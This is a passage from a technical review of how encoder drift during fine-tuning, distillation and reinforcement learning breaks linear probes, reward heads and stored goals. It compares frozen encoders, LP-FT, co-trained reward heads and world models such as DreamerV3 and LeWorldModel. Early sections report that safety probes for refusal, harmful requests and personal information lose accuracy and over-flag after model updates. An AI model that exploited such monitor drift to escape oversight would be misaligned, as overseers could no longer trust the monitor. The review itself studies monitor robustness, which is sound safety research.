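If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equally round clouds and the turn were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of their separation after a turn of θ. For the distilled models this predicts 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98%. A likely reason is that part of the turn was at right angles to the probe's weights and so did not affect the score. Tsatsos treats this as an exploratory finding because it rests on four models. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned these by comparable amounts. The size of the turn did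 not predict the change in AUC.

The probes' cut-offs transferred less well than their rankings. With the same cut-off, the same probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. A shift in the features would produce this pattern, because it moves every score by a similar amount. A robot that received a bonus whenever such a score passed a fixed threshold would now receive it in many more of the wrong states.

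### Tracking single components through reinforcement learning

The measures so far describe a whole feature space or one head, while *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* follows individual components. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Separately trained dictionaries number their components arbitrarily, so component 40 at one checkpoint may not match component 40 at the next. The study therefore trained one dictionary per layer on activations from the base model and all its checkpoints together, and kept it fixed. It then measured how each component's average activity changed over 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics.

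About ten components accounted for most of the change. Training strengthened components for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and new reasoning steps, and weakened some components for the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

Counting how many active components two checkpoints share can exaggerate how much the representation changed. The dictionary keeps only the strongest components for each input, so a slight change can replace the weakest one kept with one that had ranked just below it. This lowers the count as much as replacing the strongest component would. The study did not test a probe from an earlier checkpoint on later ones, so its results show where a head might be at risk but not whether one would fail.

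### Why the results differ

The kind of training explains part of the difference. Tsatsos compared activations for the same prompts before and after training and found cosine similarities of 0.79–0.96 for distilled models and at least 0.9998 for models trained by reinforcement learning. Those reinforcement-learning models had changed too little to test whether a probe survives. Most probes survive quantization, perhaps because it is designed to preserve the model's outputs.

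The same training documents can affect a probe's performance differently depending on which model is trained on them. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents and then applied truth probes fitted to the original models. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the probes' average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when they trained the finished chat model directly. It fell to 0.75 when they trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with the first method and to 0.83 with the second.

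Some of these drops may not come from drift in the code that the probe reads. The probes had to separate real things from fictional ones, and the training had made the models treat more fictional things as real. Because the labels describe the actual world, an unchanged probe loses accuracy when it correctly reads a model's new, false belief. The same problem affects any objective that is meant to follow the world but reads a model's judgment of it.

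Whether information moves or disappears can depend on the length of training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but their internal features continued to represent an omitted rule and its permitted equivalent as the same thing. That equivalence was lost only after orders of magnitude more steps. The time until the behavior stopped was proportional to the inverse of the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time until the features changed was proportional to its inverse square. Halving the learning rate would thus double the first time and quadruple the second.

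The words in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* faded much sooner, within 250 steps. Extra heads had made those words readable, whereas the grammar rules had helped the model make its own predictions. Features that the main task doesn't need may therefore disappear faster, though no experiment here compares the two cases directly.

The layers that move most are not always the ones where probes fail most. In the reinforcement-learning study, single components changed most near the output. Duan found large drops at most depths, and the worst method, which fine-tunes a quantized model, did most of its damage around the middle layers. Probes also lost more AUC on the model's response (0.082) than on the prompt (0.030) in a check on 12 cases.

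Much of the apparent conflict between Duan and Tsatsos comes from differences in what the probes detect. In Duan, personal-information probes had large drops in 57% of cases and harmful-request probes in 36%, but refusal probes in only 8%. Duan fitted the refusal probes on XSTest, the test set Tsatsos used, and both studies found that these probes usually survive. Duan suggests that personal information depends on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than broad distinctions. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to handle personal information differently. A reward head for a small tilt of a cup may be closer to the personal-information probe than to the refusal probe, so a team can't assume the head is safe because a probe for a broader property survived the same update.

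## Freezing the encoder

A frozen encoder always gives the same image the same features, so a reward head or goal vector that uses it cannot drift. A team can freeze one encoder for the whole agent, freeze a copy that only the objective uses, or keep the encoder frozen while fitting the head and then train both.

| Option | What stays fixed | What keeps changing | Memory | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
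| One frozen encoder for the whole agent | Encoder and objective | Policy and world model | Less than training the same encoder | Less than training the same encoder |
| A frozen copy for the objective | The copy and the objective | The policy's own encoder, the policy and the world model | A second set of encoder weights | A second encoder pass for every input scored |
| Freeze, fit the head, then fine-tune | The encoder, until the head fits | Encoder and head afterward | Same as ordinary fine-tuning | Slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning |

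An encoder's features can change even when its weights are frozen. Some encoders use batch normalization, which rescales features using averages taken over many inputs, and the features change if those averages keep updating. Keeping the features fixed therefore requires freezing the averages and the image preprocessing as well as the weights.

### An early case: curiosity rewards

Researchers described the problem in 2018 while working on *curiosity rewards*, which reward an agent for reaching states that it can't yet predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

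r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

where φ(x′) is the feature vector of the next image and f is a learned model that predicts it from the current image x and the action a. This reward changes during training for two reasons. The model f improves, which is intended, because familiar states should stop being rewarding. The features φ may also change as their encoder learns, and Burda and colleagues wanted as little of this as possible because agents learn poorly from a moving reward. They concluded that good features should be compact, contain all the important information, and be stable.

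*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested how much stability matters by comparing four kinds of features. Raw pixels and the output of a frozen network with random weights are stable. The other two kinds came from encoders that kept learning, one to compress and reconstruct images and the other to predict the action that led from one image to the next (*inverse dynamics*). The policy had its own network, so the features were used only to compute the reward.

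The agents trained on curiosity alone, with game scores used only for evaluation. Across 48 Atari games, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of games, compared with 70% for agents with frozen random features. The inverse-dynamics features did better than the random ones in 55% of games. Raw pixels are also stable but did badly everywhere, so stability alone was not enough for good performance.

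The frozen random features did worse than inverse-dynamics features when the images changed. With either kind of features, agents trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* learned the second level, also set in daylight, faster than agents starting from scratch. On the third level, which has night-time colours, the earlier training helped only the agents with inverse-dynamics features.

These results don't isolate the effect of freezing, because random and inverse-dynamics features differ in the information they hold as well as in their stability. A cleaner test would pre-train an inverse-dynamics encoder and then freeze it. Burda and colleagues considered this but pointed out that an agent acting at random collects images mostly near its starting point. A robot team that freezes its encoder early has the same problem, since the encoder has trained only on the states the robot has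 reached so far.

### One frozen encoder for the whole agent

The V-JEPA 2 robot arm uses a single frozen encoder for the current image, the goal and the world model's predictions. This arrangement is the simplest to maintain because everything the team stores belongs to one version of the encoder.

Freezing the encoder saves memory during training. The widely used Adam optimizer stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains, in addition to the weight itself. At four bytes per number, an encoder with 88 million weights needs about 1.4 GB when trained and 0.35 GB when frozen. Training the encoder also requires storing its intermediate results, which increases the difference.

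If the images are fixed, the team can encode each one once and store the features, although the features may take more space than the images. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) tested two widely used image encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. The version of DINOv2 they used outputs 256 × 384 numbers per image, or about 393 KB, while the uncompressed image takes 151 KB. CLIP outputs only 768 numbers, or about 3 KB.

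A pre-trained encoder may also be much larger than the one it replaces. The encoder that Jones and colleagues trained from scratch had 5.1 million weights, while DINOv2 had 21 million and CLIP 88 million. The robot has to run the larger network on every camera frame, even if its weights are frozen.

Many agents add a trainable layer on top of the frozen encoder, and that layer's output can still drift. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) built such agents in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward predictor used features computed after the trainable layer, so its inputs kept changing. The predictor could adjust because it kept training on true rewards, but a stored head or goal vector could not. A team should therefore define its stored objective on the frozen encoder's output.

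### A frozen copy for the objective

If the policy needs features that the frozen encoder lacks, the team can let the policy's encoder train and keep a frozen copy, E₀, for the objective:

r(x) = w·E₀(x) + b

Unlike a target network, E₀ never updates. The team can retrain the policy's encoder as often as it likes without touching w or b.

The frozen copy of the encoder takes up memory and has to process every input that the objective scores. *LP-SFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, also needs the outputs of a frozen original model at each training step. Because the training texts are fixed, it computes these outputs once in advance and then trains without the original model in memory. A robot that learns by acting keeps producing new images, so its frozen copy has to keep running.

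Agents that plan with a world model face a further difficulty, because the world model predicts the agent's own features and E₀ accepts only images. The team can train the world model to predict E₀'s features as well, or it can score real images with E₀ and train a separate reward predictor on those scores. The team has to keep training that predictor as long as the agent's features keep changing.

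#### A test on a language model

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares a frozen copy of the encoder with one that keeps training. The experiment used a language model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary reward model scored each response, and a small network added a bonus computed from embeddings of the prompt and the response. The small network's weights were fixed before reinforcement learning began, so it was a stored objective in the sense used here.

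In one condition the embeddings came from a frozen copy of the starting model, and in the other from the model in training. The frozen copy needed no extra memory because this kind of training already keeps one to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model compares responses, the win rate was 90.8% with the frozen copy, 87.1% with the model in training, and 84.3% without any bonus. The bonus still helped when its features drifted, but less than half as much.

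The gap in the variance of the bonus, 0.002 against 0.087, is harder to interpret. If the encoder and the bonus network are both frozen, the same prompt and response get the same bonus at every step, so the variance should be zero, not 0.002. The scored texts probably changed during training, and part of the 0.087 may come from changes in the responses instead of drift. The paper doesn't specify which texts were scored.

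The study has a single author and tests only one base model. It doesn't report the number of runs or error bars for the comparison, although the 3.7-point gap is large compared with the spread of about 0.5 points in the paper's main results. The experiment is reasonable evidence that drift can make a learned reward less useful, but the size of the loss may not carry over to other systems. The ordinary reward model also continued to guide training when the bonus drifted, and a robot with a single stored head would have no such backup.

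### Freezing first and fine-tuning later

*Linear probing* fits only a linear head on a frozen encoder. LP-FT starts with linear probing, then fine-tunes the encoder and head together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain why this order matters in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Fine-tuning usually starts with a random or zero head, which makes large errors, and training reduces them by changing the head and the encoder together. With a linear encoder φ(x) = Bx, head w and target r, a training example with error e = w·Bx − r changes B by an amount proportional to −e·wxᵀ. Larger errors cause larger changes, and each change affects only the features of inputs that are not orthogonal to x. The features of the training inputs therefore change while the features of inputs orthogonal to all of them stay the same, and the head ends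 up fitting only the changed features.

For example, suppose an encoder computes a single feature, φ = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ measures how upright a red cup is and x₂ measures how upright a blue cup is. The correct reward is 2φ, but the training images contain only red cups, so x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing gives a head weight of 2, which is correct for both colours. If the team instead trains the encoder and head together from a head weight of 0, the head weight and the encoder's weight on x₁ rise until their product is 2. With small training steps, the head weight ends at about 1.25 and the encoder's weight on x₁ at about 1.60. The encoder's weight on x₂ remains 1, because no training image contained a blue cup. An upright red cup then scores 2 and an equally upright blue cup scores 1.25. With a cut-off of 1.5, the robot would treat the blue cup as fallen.

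If fine-tuning starts from the head weight of 2, the error on the training images is already zero, so neither the head nor the encoder changes, and blue cups keep the correct score.

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on image classification. They trained on six datasets and evaluated on images similar to the training data and on ten sets of images from different sources. For example, they tested a classifier trained on sketches on photographs.

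| Method | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using the different images, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Fine-tuning did better when the new images closely resembled the old ones, and it can also do better when the pre-trained features are poor.

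On one dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT moved the features about 18 times less than fine-tuning did. The two methods needed about the same amount of compute, because fitting a linear head adds little.

LP-FT reduces drift but does not prevent it. Only the head trained alongside the encoder can adjust to the remaining drift, so after fine-tuning the team still has to test every other head, goal vector and cut-off that uses the same encoder.

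#### When the new task needs a new feature

The proof that LP-FT leaves features undistorted assumes that the pre-trained features are perfect for the task. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies what happens when a feature is missing. In its simulation, a small network had already learned 20 of the 21 features that determined the correct output and had to learn the last one from 4,000 examples.

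During linear probing, the head can't use the missing feature, so it gives the other 20 features weights that partly make up for its absence. Those weights have to change once the network learns the missing feature during fine-tuning. The encoder trains at the same rate as the head, so the other 20 features change as well. LP-FT performed well at first, but its accuracy on new data later worsened, and it ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT only delays the distortion.

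They measured distortion by refitting the head and checking how well the network could still do its original task. Features that had moved would not count as distorted if a new head could correct for the movement. The distortion they found therefore means the features held the old information less accurately, and refitting a stored reward head would not have fully restored it.

Training the head much faster than the encoder worked better. The network learned the new feature with almost no distortion of the old ones, though it needed more passes through the data. These results come from small two-layer networks, so they don't establish how often linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) fails in large encoders.

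The two studies suggest checking the head's error on its training data after linear probing. If the error is still large, the encoder probably lacks something the task needs, and fine-tuning is likely to move the existing features. In that case, a separate frozen copy of the encoder is safer for any objective already in use.

### What frozen features cost an agent

A frozen encoder can't adapt to the agent's task. Schneider and colleagues tested how much this matters in two agents that learn world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. They tried eight families of public image encoders and some that they had trained on images from the tasks. On ten simulated control tasks, agents that learned their features from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with frozen encoders, and performed better on average with colours, sizes and objects held out from training.

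Reward prediction was probably the weak point. On a pendulum swing-up task, agents with frozen encoders predicted the next state about as well as the others but usually predicted rewards less accurately. Across encoders, task performance correlated negatively with reward error (−0.66) and only weakly with error in predicting the next state (−0.22). Pre-training on general images doesn't specifically preserve the details that a particular reward depends on. However, this analysis covers only one task, and one agent with a frozen encoder predicted rewards well but still performed poorly.

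Jones and colleagues repeated part of this work with DreamerV3, on tasks where a robot arm picks up objects or a simulated car drives on a motorway. They compared encoders trained from scratch with frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. When the arm met new objects in slightly different positions, the encoder trained from scratch again did best.

Larger visual changes reversed the result. When a darker table replaced the light wooden one, the agent trained from scratch performed worse than one acting at random, while the agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28% of its original performance. In the driving task, rain, fog and darkness reduced the performance of the agent trained from scratch by 79% in the milder setting and 87% in the harder one. With a frozen DINOv2, the losses were 6% and 33%.

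These findings are compatible because the agents in the two kinds of test saw different amounts of the relevant variation during training. Schneider and colleagues trained their agents with many colours and sizes, then tested them on held-out examples of the same kinds of variation. An encoder trained from scratch could learn to cope with this variation while learning what the reward required. In the harder tests by Jones and colleagues, the table texture or weather had hardly varied during training. The encoder trained from scratch therefore had no examples to teach it that these things didn't matter, whereas DINOv2 and CLIP had already been trained on 142 million and 400 million images.

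A frozen encoder is therefore more attractive if the robot will encounter kinds of visual change that are missing from its training data. If the team can include those changes in training, learning the features from scratch may work better. The evidence that freezing helps under large changes comes from only two environments, with three runs per agent.

Schneider and colleagues suggested that frozen features slow learning because the agent can't adapt them. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in learning speed between frozen and fine-tuned encoders, which counts against that explanation. Both studies used rewards from the simulator, so they measured how freezing affects an agent's performance, not whether a stored objective stays correct.

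Partial fine-tuning may be a compromise. Jones and colleagues trained only the last quarter of the encoder's layers, and in three of four combinations of encoder and task, this gave the best performance under the largest visual change. A stored head that uses the frozen layers' output would not drift, while the policy could use the trained layers. They did not test such a head, and it would work only if the frozen layers already contain the information it needs.

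### What freezing cannot fix

Freezing can't add information that the encoder lacks. In the driving task, the agent with a frozen CLIP encoder performed much worse than all the others, which Jones and colleagues attribute to CLIP's lack of spatial detail. Before committing to an encoder, a team can check for such gaps by training a new head on its labelled anchor images.

Freezing also does not protect against distribution shift, such as the arrival of glass cups. *BIRD* (2025) points out that when the encoder is frozen, a model's robustness depends largely on what the encoder learned in pre-training.

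Finally, a stable distance may still be the wrong one to minimize. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, froze both an image encoder and a world model, then had a planner move a ball toward the position in a goal image. The planner preferred actions whose predicted features were close to those of the goal. In one task, a wall with a doorway divided the space into two rooms, so a ball just across the wall from the goal could look close to it but still have far to travel. The planner succeeded in 21 of 25 cases when the ball started in the same room as the goal, but in only 6 of 25 when it started in the other.

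Mylonas and Spyropoulos left the encoder and world model frozen and trained a small network to transform the features just before the planner measured distance. They trained it on attempts that reached the goal, so that it placed later images closer to the goal than earlier ones. Training began with starting positions near the goal, where the original distance already worked well, and gradually moved outward.

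With the new distance, the planner succeeded in 24 of the 25 cases that started in the other room. Overall success rose from 54% to 98% in that maze and from 82% to 96% in a second one. The tests covered only 50 cases in each of two simple simulated environments, and training for the first maze took 6,121 attempts. The small network also becomes part of the objective, so a team that uses one has to freeze it and store it with the goal image and the encoder.

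## Training the encoder and the objective together

A frozen encoder can't learn details that the reward turns out to depend on. A team can instead train the encoder and the reward head at the same time, on saved experience that includes the correct rewards.

### One training step in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the two agents that Schneider and colleagues gave frozen encoders, normally learn their features from scratch. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3. The agent saves every image, action and reward in a *replay buffer*, along with whether the episode continued.

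Each training step draws 16 sequences of 64 time steps from this buffer. The encoder turns every image into features, with the help of a running memory of the earlier images and actions. Four errors then drive the training:

- A decoder rebuilds the image from the features, and the agent compares the result with the saved image.
- The reward head predicts the reward, which the agent compares with the saved reward.
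- A third head predicts whether the episode continues.
- The world model predicts the features before the image arrives, and the agent compares this prediction with the encoder's output.

All four errors change the encoder. The fourth mainly pulls the world model toward the encoder, but it also pulls the encoder toward the world model with a smaller weight. The policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates, and the errors from this training do not change the encoder.

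Each small update to the encoder comes with a small update to the reward head that moves its predictions toward the saved rewards, so there is no separate refitting step.

### One training step in TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2024) built *TD-MPC2* without a decoder. Each training step draws 256 sequences of three actions. The encoder processes the first observation, and the world model predicts the features that follow each action. The agent compares these predictions with the encoder's features for the observation that followed, and the predicted reward with the saved one. It also predicts the *value*, the total reward it expects from then on.

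Errors in all three predictions reach the encoder through the first observation. The later observations only provide targets, so training can't reduce the feature error by moving those targets.

Values have a weaker connection to the outside world than rewards do. The target for a value is the saved reward plus the agent's discounted estimate of the next state's value, which comes from a delayed copy of the value network. Without the saved rewards, the value network would be trained only on its own estimates.

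### Why the head can follow the features

Let φₜ be the encoder after t training steps and rᵢ the reward saved with image xᵢ. A linear head is trained to minimize

Σᵢ (w·φₜ(xᵢ) + c − rᵢ)²

The features φₜ(xᵢ) change during training, but rᵢ stays the same because a sensor, a game or a person produced it without using the features. If the features have changed from φ₀ to Aφ₀, the weights that minimize this sum are A⁻ᵀw₀, the same correction that a team would otherwise have to make after an update. Training moves the head toward these weights, and nobody needs to know A. The heads in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are small nonlinear networks, but training on saved rewards keeps them matched to the changing features in the same way.

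The head always lags slightly behind the encoder. Suppose an upright cup should score 1 and a fallen cup 0. Each encoder update lowers the score of upright cups by 0.001, and each head update removes 1% of the remaining error. The score for upright cups settles at about 0.9, where the two effects balance. If the labels then stop, the head stops updating, and if the encoder keeps drifting in the same direction, upright cups score 0 after about 900 more updates, the same as fallen ones.

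When the labels stop, the encoder is also no longer trained to keep the information that the reward depends on. While the reward error still reaches the encoder, features that help predict the reward tend to survive. Without that error, training on the other losses may gradually erase them, and a new head fitted later might not recover the objective.

### Which states the labels must cover

A steady supply of labels is not enough if they all come from the same few situations. As the robot improves, it knocks over fewer cups, and a replay buffer of limited size discards its oldest entries, so images of fallen cups gradually disappear from the buffer. The head's average error may stay low while its scores for fallen cups become inaccurate. A team can prevent this by permanently keeping some labelled examples of rare and failed states and including some of them in every round of training.

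Coverage matters even more when the agent uses the head to plan. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained TD-MPC2 only on saved demonstrations. It succeeded in 12% of attempts at Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in 4% of attempts at moving a cube with a robot arm. Imitating the demonstrations succeeded in 75% and 84% of attempts, respectively. The researchers suspect that the planner chose actions unlike any in the demonstrations, for which the model's predictions were wrong. An agent that collects its own data would try such actions, receive the true reward and correct its predictions.

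If a team will get no new labels, it can still use the old objective's scores as labels for the new head. Before training resumes, it runs the old encoder and head on a large set of images and stores each score with its image. These labels include the old head's mistakes, and they constrain the new head only on images similar to the saved ones.

### What to store and what to refresh

Saved rewards can anchor the head only if the team can pass the matching observations through the current encoder, so the team must keep the observations themselves.

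| Item | What to store | After the encoder changes |
|---|---|---|
| Past experience | Raw observations and actions | Encode again when training uses them |
| A goal | The goal image | Encode again and remeasure the cut-off |
| A reward from a sensor, a game or a person | The reward | Keep it |
| A reward computed from features | The observation and the goal image | Compute it again |
| A reward from a separate reward model | The observation and the model's version | Keep it unless the reward model also changes |

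A reward can go out of date even if the encoder stays the same. If the team decides that an upright cup must now also stand on its mark, the buffer still contains rewards assigned under the old rule. Unless the team relabels the saved observations or discards their rewards, the head learns a mixture of the two rules.

The newer version of DreamerV3 stores feature vectors in its buffer alongside raw data, so that a sequence taken from the middle of an episode can start with the right memory. Whenever a training step recomputes these vectors, the agent overwrites the stored ones.

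Raw storage takes more disk space and can slow training. Compressed video saves space, but reading a late frame can require decoding all the frames before it. On Push-T data, Maes and colleagues read 1,331 samples per second from video files and 4,815 from a storage format designed for machine learning. Re-encoding such a buffer one batch at a time is manageable, but re-encoding a very large archive may not be.

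### Goal-reaching agents that retrain their encoder

Some agents receive no external reward and instead practise reaching goals they choose from the feature space. Studying them directly tests what happens when an encoder and its goals change together.

RIG is the best-known early example. Its encoder is part of an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compresses an image into features and rebuilds the image from them. Training keeps the features of typical images close to a standard normal distribution, so the agent can draw a random vector z from that distribution and use it as a goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 when its current features are within distance δ of z. The images it sees on the way become new training data for the autoencoder.

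*Imagine Beyond! Distributionally Robust Auto-Encoding for State Space Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift in this loop. The policy has to handle features whose meaning changes, and the autoencoder has to handle images from newly reached places. The agent can't explore without the second shift.

RIG often gets stuck because its autoencoder learns mainly from places the agent visits often. Random goals then decode to those same places, so pursuing them doesn't take the agent any further. Skew-Fit, a later method, gives rare images more weight in the autoencoder's training, but these weights can change abruptly, which makes training unstable. Castanet and colleagues proposed DRAG, in which a slowly trained network sets the weights, so that similar images receive similar weights.

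The experiments compared RIG, Skew-Fit and DRAG in four simulated mazes and on a robot arm surrounded by walls, with six runs of 4 million steps per environment. The autoencoder was trained every 5,000 steps at first and every 10,000 later. Success was measured on goals spread evenly over each environment, using the agent's true position instead of its features. RIG stopped improving early, Skew-Fit often got past that point but was unreliable, and DRAG reached about 80% of the goals. Even with the best additional rule for choosing goals, RIG reached less than 60% on average.

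The researchers also measured how far the features moved between two checkpoints t − 1 and t:

dₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖μₜ(xᵢ) − μₜ₋₁(xᵢ)‖

Here μₜ(x) is the center of the distribution that the encoder assigns to image x, and the n images come evenly from the whole environment. In the mazes, the features of RIG, the agent that had learned to reach the fewest places, almost stopped moving after a while. DRAG's features kept moving more, and the amount of movement varied less between runs.

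Like any average displacement, this measure can't show whether a particular old goal still represents the same place. DRAG doesn't depend on old goals for long, since a maze episode lasts 50 steps and the encoder changes only every few thousand steps. But if a team wants to keep a goal for months, and that goal began as a random vector with no photograph, the team should decode it into an image with the decoder from the same version and store the image.

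Testing each agent by its true position also avoids the problem of how to tell when the agent has really reached a goal, which Castanet and colleagues acknowledge they didn't address in DRAG. DRAG's reward still depends on distance in feature space. Retraining keeps the goal and the current image in the same feature space, but the method doesn't check that the cut-off δ still corresponds to the same physical distance.

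### Collapse when the encoder predicts itself

Autoencoders and DreamerV3 must rebuild the image, which forces their features to differ between images. Other world models predict only features. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe such a model, which learns from saved images and actions without any rewards. Its main training error is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

where zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's output for the next image and ẑₜ₊₁ is the world model's prediction of it. The encoder can reduce this error to zero by collapsing to a constant, which is easy to predict.

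Training a reward head at the same time makes complete collapse less likely, because a constant can't predict rewards that vary. However, it protects only the information that the rewards depend on. If the robot has been rewarded only for upright cups, its features may stop encoding the cups' colours, and a later goal that involves colour would fail. If almost every saved reward is zero, even the information about whether a cup is upright has little protection.

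PLDM, an earlier world model that trains its own encoder, adds terms based on a method called VICReg to its training loss. One term penalizes any feature whose standard deviation across a batch of images falls below 1, which discourages features from becoming constant. The features could still all be copies of one another, so a second term penalizes covariance between different features. Other terms keep the features of consecutive images close together, spread the features over time, and train the model to recover the action from two successive feature vectors.

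The full training loss has seven terms and six adjustable weights. When Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings on Push-T, the best one had two of the six weights at zero. A setting chosen for one task may not suit another, so preventing collapse this way can take a lot of tuning.

LeWorldModel replaces these terms with a single one, SIGReg. It projects the features of a batch onto 1,024 random directions, producing a list of numbers for each direction. A statistical test measures how far each list is from a standard normal distribution, and SIGReg is the average of the results. If the features collapse, the numbers within each list are all the same and the penalty is large. If the features follow a standard normal distribution in every direction, their joint distribution is also standard normal, so their dimensions have equal spread and are uncorrelated.

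The loss then has one important weight to choose, the weight on the penalty. On Push-T, success stayed above 80% for weights between 0.01 and 0.2 but fell sharply at 0.5, where the penalty began to outweigh the prediction error. Adding a decoder to the training as a further safeguard reduced success from 96% to 86%.

#### What SIGReg implies for stored goals

SIGReg also limits some kinds of drift, although its designers introduced it only to prevent collapse. Suppose the features are φ at one checkpoint and Aφ + b at a second, and both are standard normal. The mean must still be zero, so b = 0, and the covariance must still be the identity matrix, so AAᵀ = I. The features can therefore change only by a rotation or a reflection.

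Re-encoding the goal image would then be enough to keep the old objective. PLDM's variance term gives less protection because it only sets a minimum, so a feature can stretch above it without penalty. These conclusions are exact only for linear changes and perfectly normal features, which no trained encoder produces. Nobody appears to have tested stored goals across LeWorldModel's checkpoints.

### LeWorldModel against a frozen encoder

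DINO-WM, the natural comparison for LeWorldModel, trains a world model on features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder, so the features can't collapse or drift. Both systems plan toward an encoded goal image, much as V-JEPA 2 does with a robot arm.

| Task and study | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM (frozen) | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, *LeWorldModel* | 96% | 92% | 78% |
| Push-T, *stable-worldmodel* | 94% | 92% | 78% |
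| Moving a cube, *stable-worldmodel* | 72% | 86% | 62% |

The first row averages three training runs, each tested on the same 50 attempts. LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM in that row is two attempts out of 50, too few to establish that it is better. The two studies share their lead authors, so the second row isn't independent confirmation.

LeWorldModel also did better at Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to take up a given position. The frozen encoder did better on the cube task, which has the most complex images, and in Two-Room, the simplest task, where a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Maes and colleagues suggest that features from such a simple environment can't easily fill a high-dimensional normal distribution, and that SIGReg distorts them by pushing them toward that distribution.

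LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM in Two-Room, even though its features contained the dot's position. A linear probe could read the position from them with a correlation of 0.996, as high as for PLDM. The distances between LeWorldModel's features, or the predictions made from those features, were less useful for planning.

In the cube task, some information was missing from LeWorldModel's features or hard to extract from them. Probes predicted the cube's position well from both LeWorldModel's and DINO-WM's features. For the gripper's rotation, however, a linear probe reached a correlation of 0.83 using DINO-WM's features and only 0.12 using LeWorldModel's. A nonlinear probe raised these to 0.92 and 0.21. LeWorldModel was trained without rewards, and nothing in its training specifically required it to represent rotation. A team that wanted to reward a small tilt of a cup could face the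 same problem.

LeWorldModel has about 15 million weights and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM because it represents an image with about 200 times fewer vectors. When both models had the same amount of computation for planning, LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM on the cube task too.

Neither approach handled visual changes reliably. When Maes and colleagues changed the colour of the agent in Push-T, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% to 12% and DINO-WM's fell from 20% to 18%. When they changed the agent's size, LeWorldModel fell to 22% and DINO-WM to 4%. The starting rates in these tests were far below those in the main comparison, so the results are weak evidence about which model is more robust overall.

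### Heads that keep chosen content readable

A team that wants a property to stay readable, even though the main task doesn't need it, can add a head for that property and keep training the head along with the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests this on a 160-million-parameter language model. Linear heads on a middle layer predict which words from a chosen list occurred in the recent text. The labels come from the text itself, so they never run out.

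With 64 chosen words, newly fitted probes reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for a model without the heads. The heads increased the model's error in predicting text by 0.010 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of that error), or roughly 1% in perplexity. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true increase could be zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats, or about 15–22% in perplexity, because a layer with 768 features has little room for 512 extra properties.

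The first attempt with 512 words failed, although the training error looked normal. Most of the words are absent from most texts, so the heads got a low error by always predicting "absent", and new probes recovered no more information than before. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed this. A reward head for rare successes can fail in the same way, so a team should check the head's scores on successes separately and fit a new probe as an independent test.

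Earlier measurements on this model showed that the chosen words fade quickly once the heads are removed. Training on new text of the same kind doesn't prevent this, but training the heads on every tenth step was enough to keep most of the content. After 2,000 steps, new probes identified the right word out of 64 in 89% of cases, compared with 99% at the start and 17% when the heads had been removed. These results come from single runs, and the study didn't measure how much the occasional training worsened the model's text prediction.

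The heads had no effect on words outside the list, so the team has to choose the properties in advance. The model may also not use the content that can be read from its activations. When the researcher replaced the activations at the layer the heads read, the model's behaviour barely changed. A co-trained head can therefore keep a monitor working without making the monitored property influence the model's decisions.

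### A fixed cost on learned features

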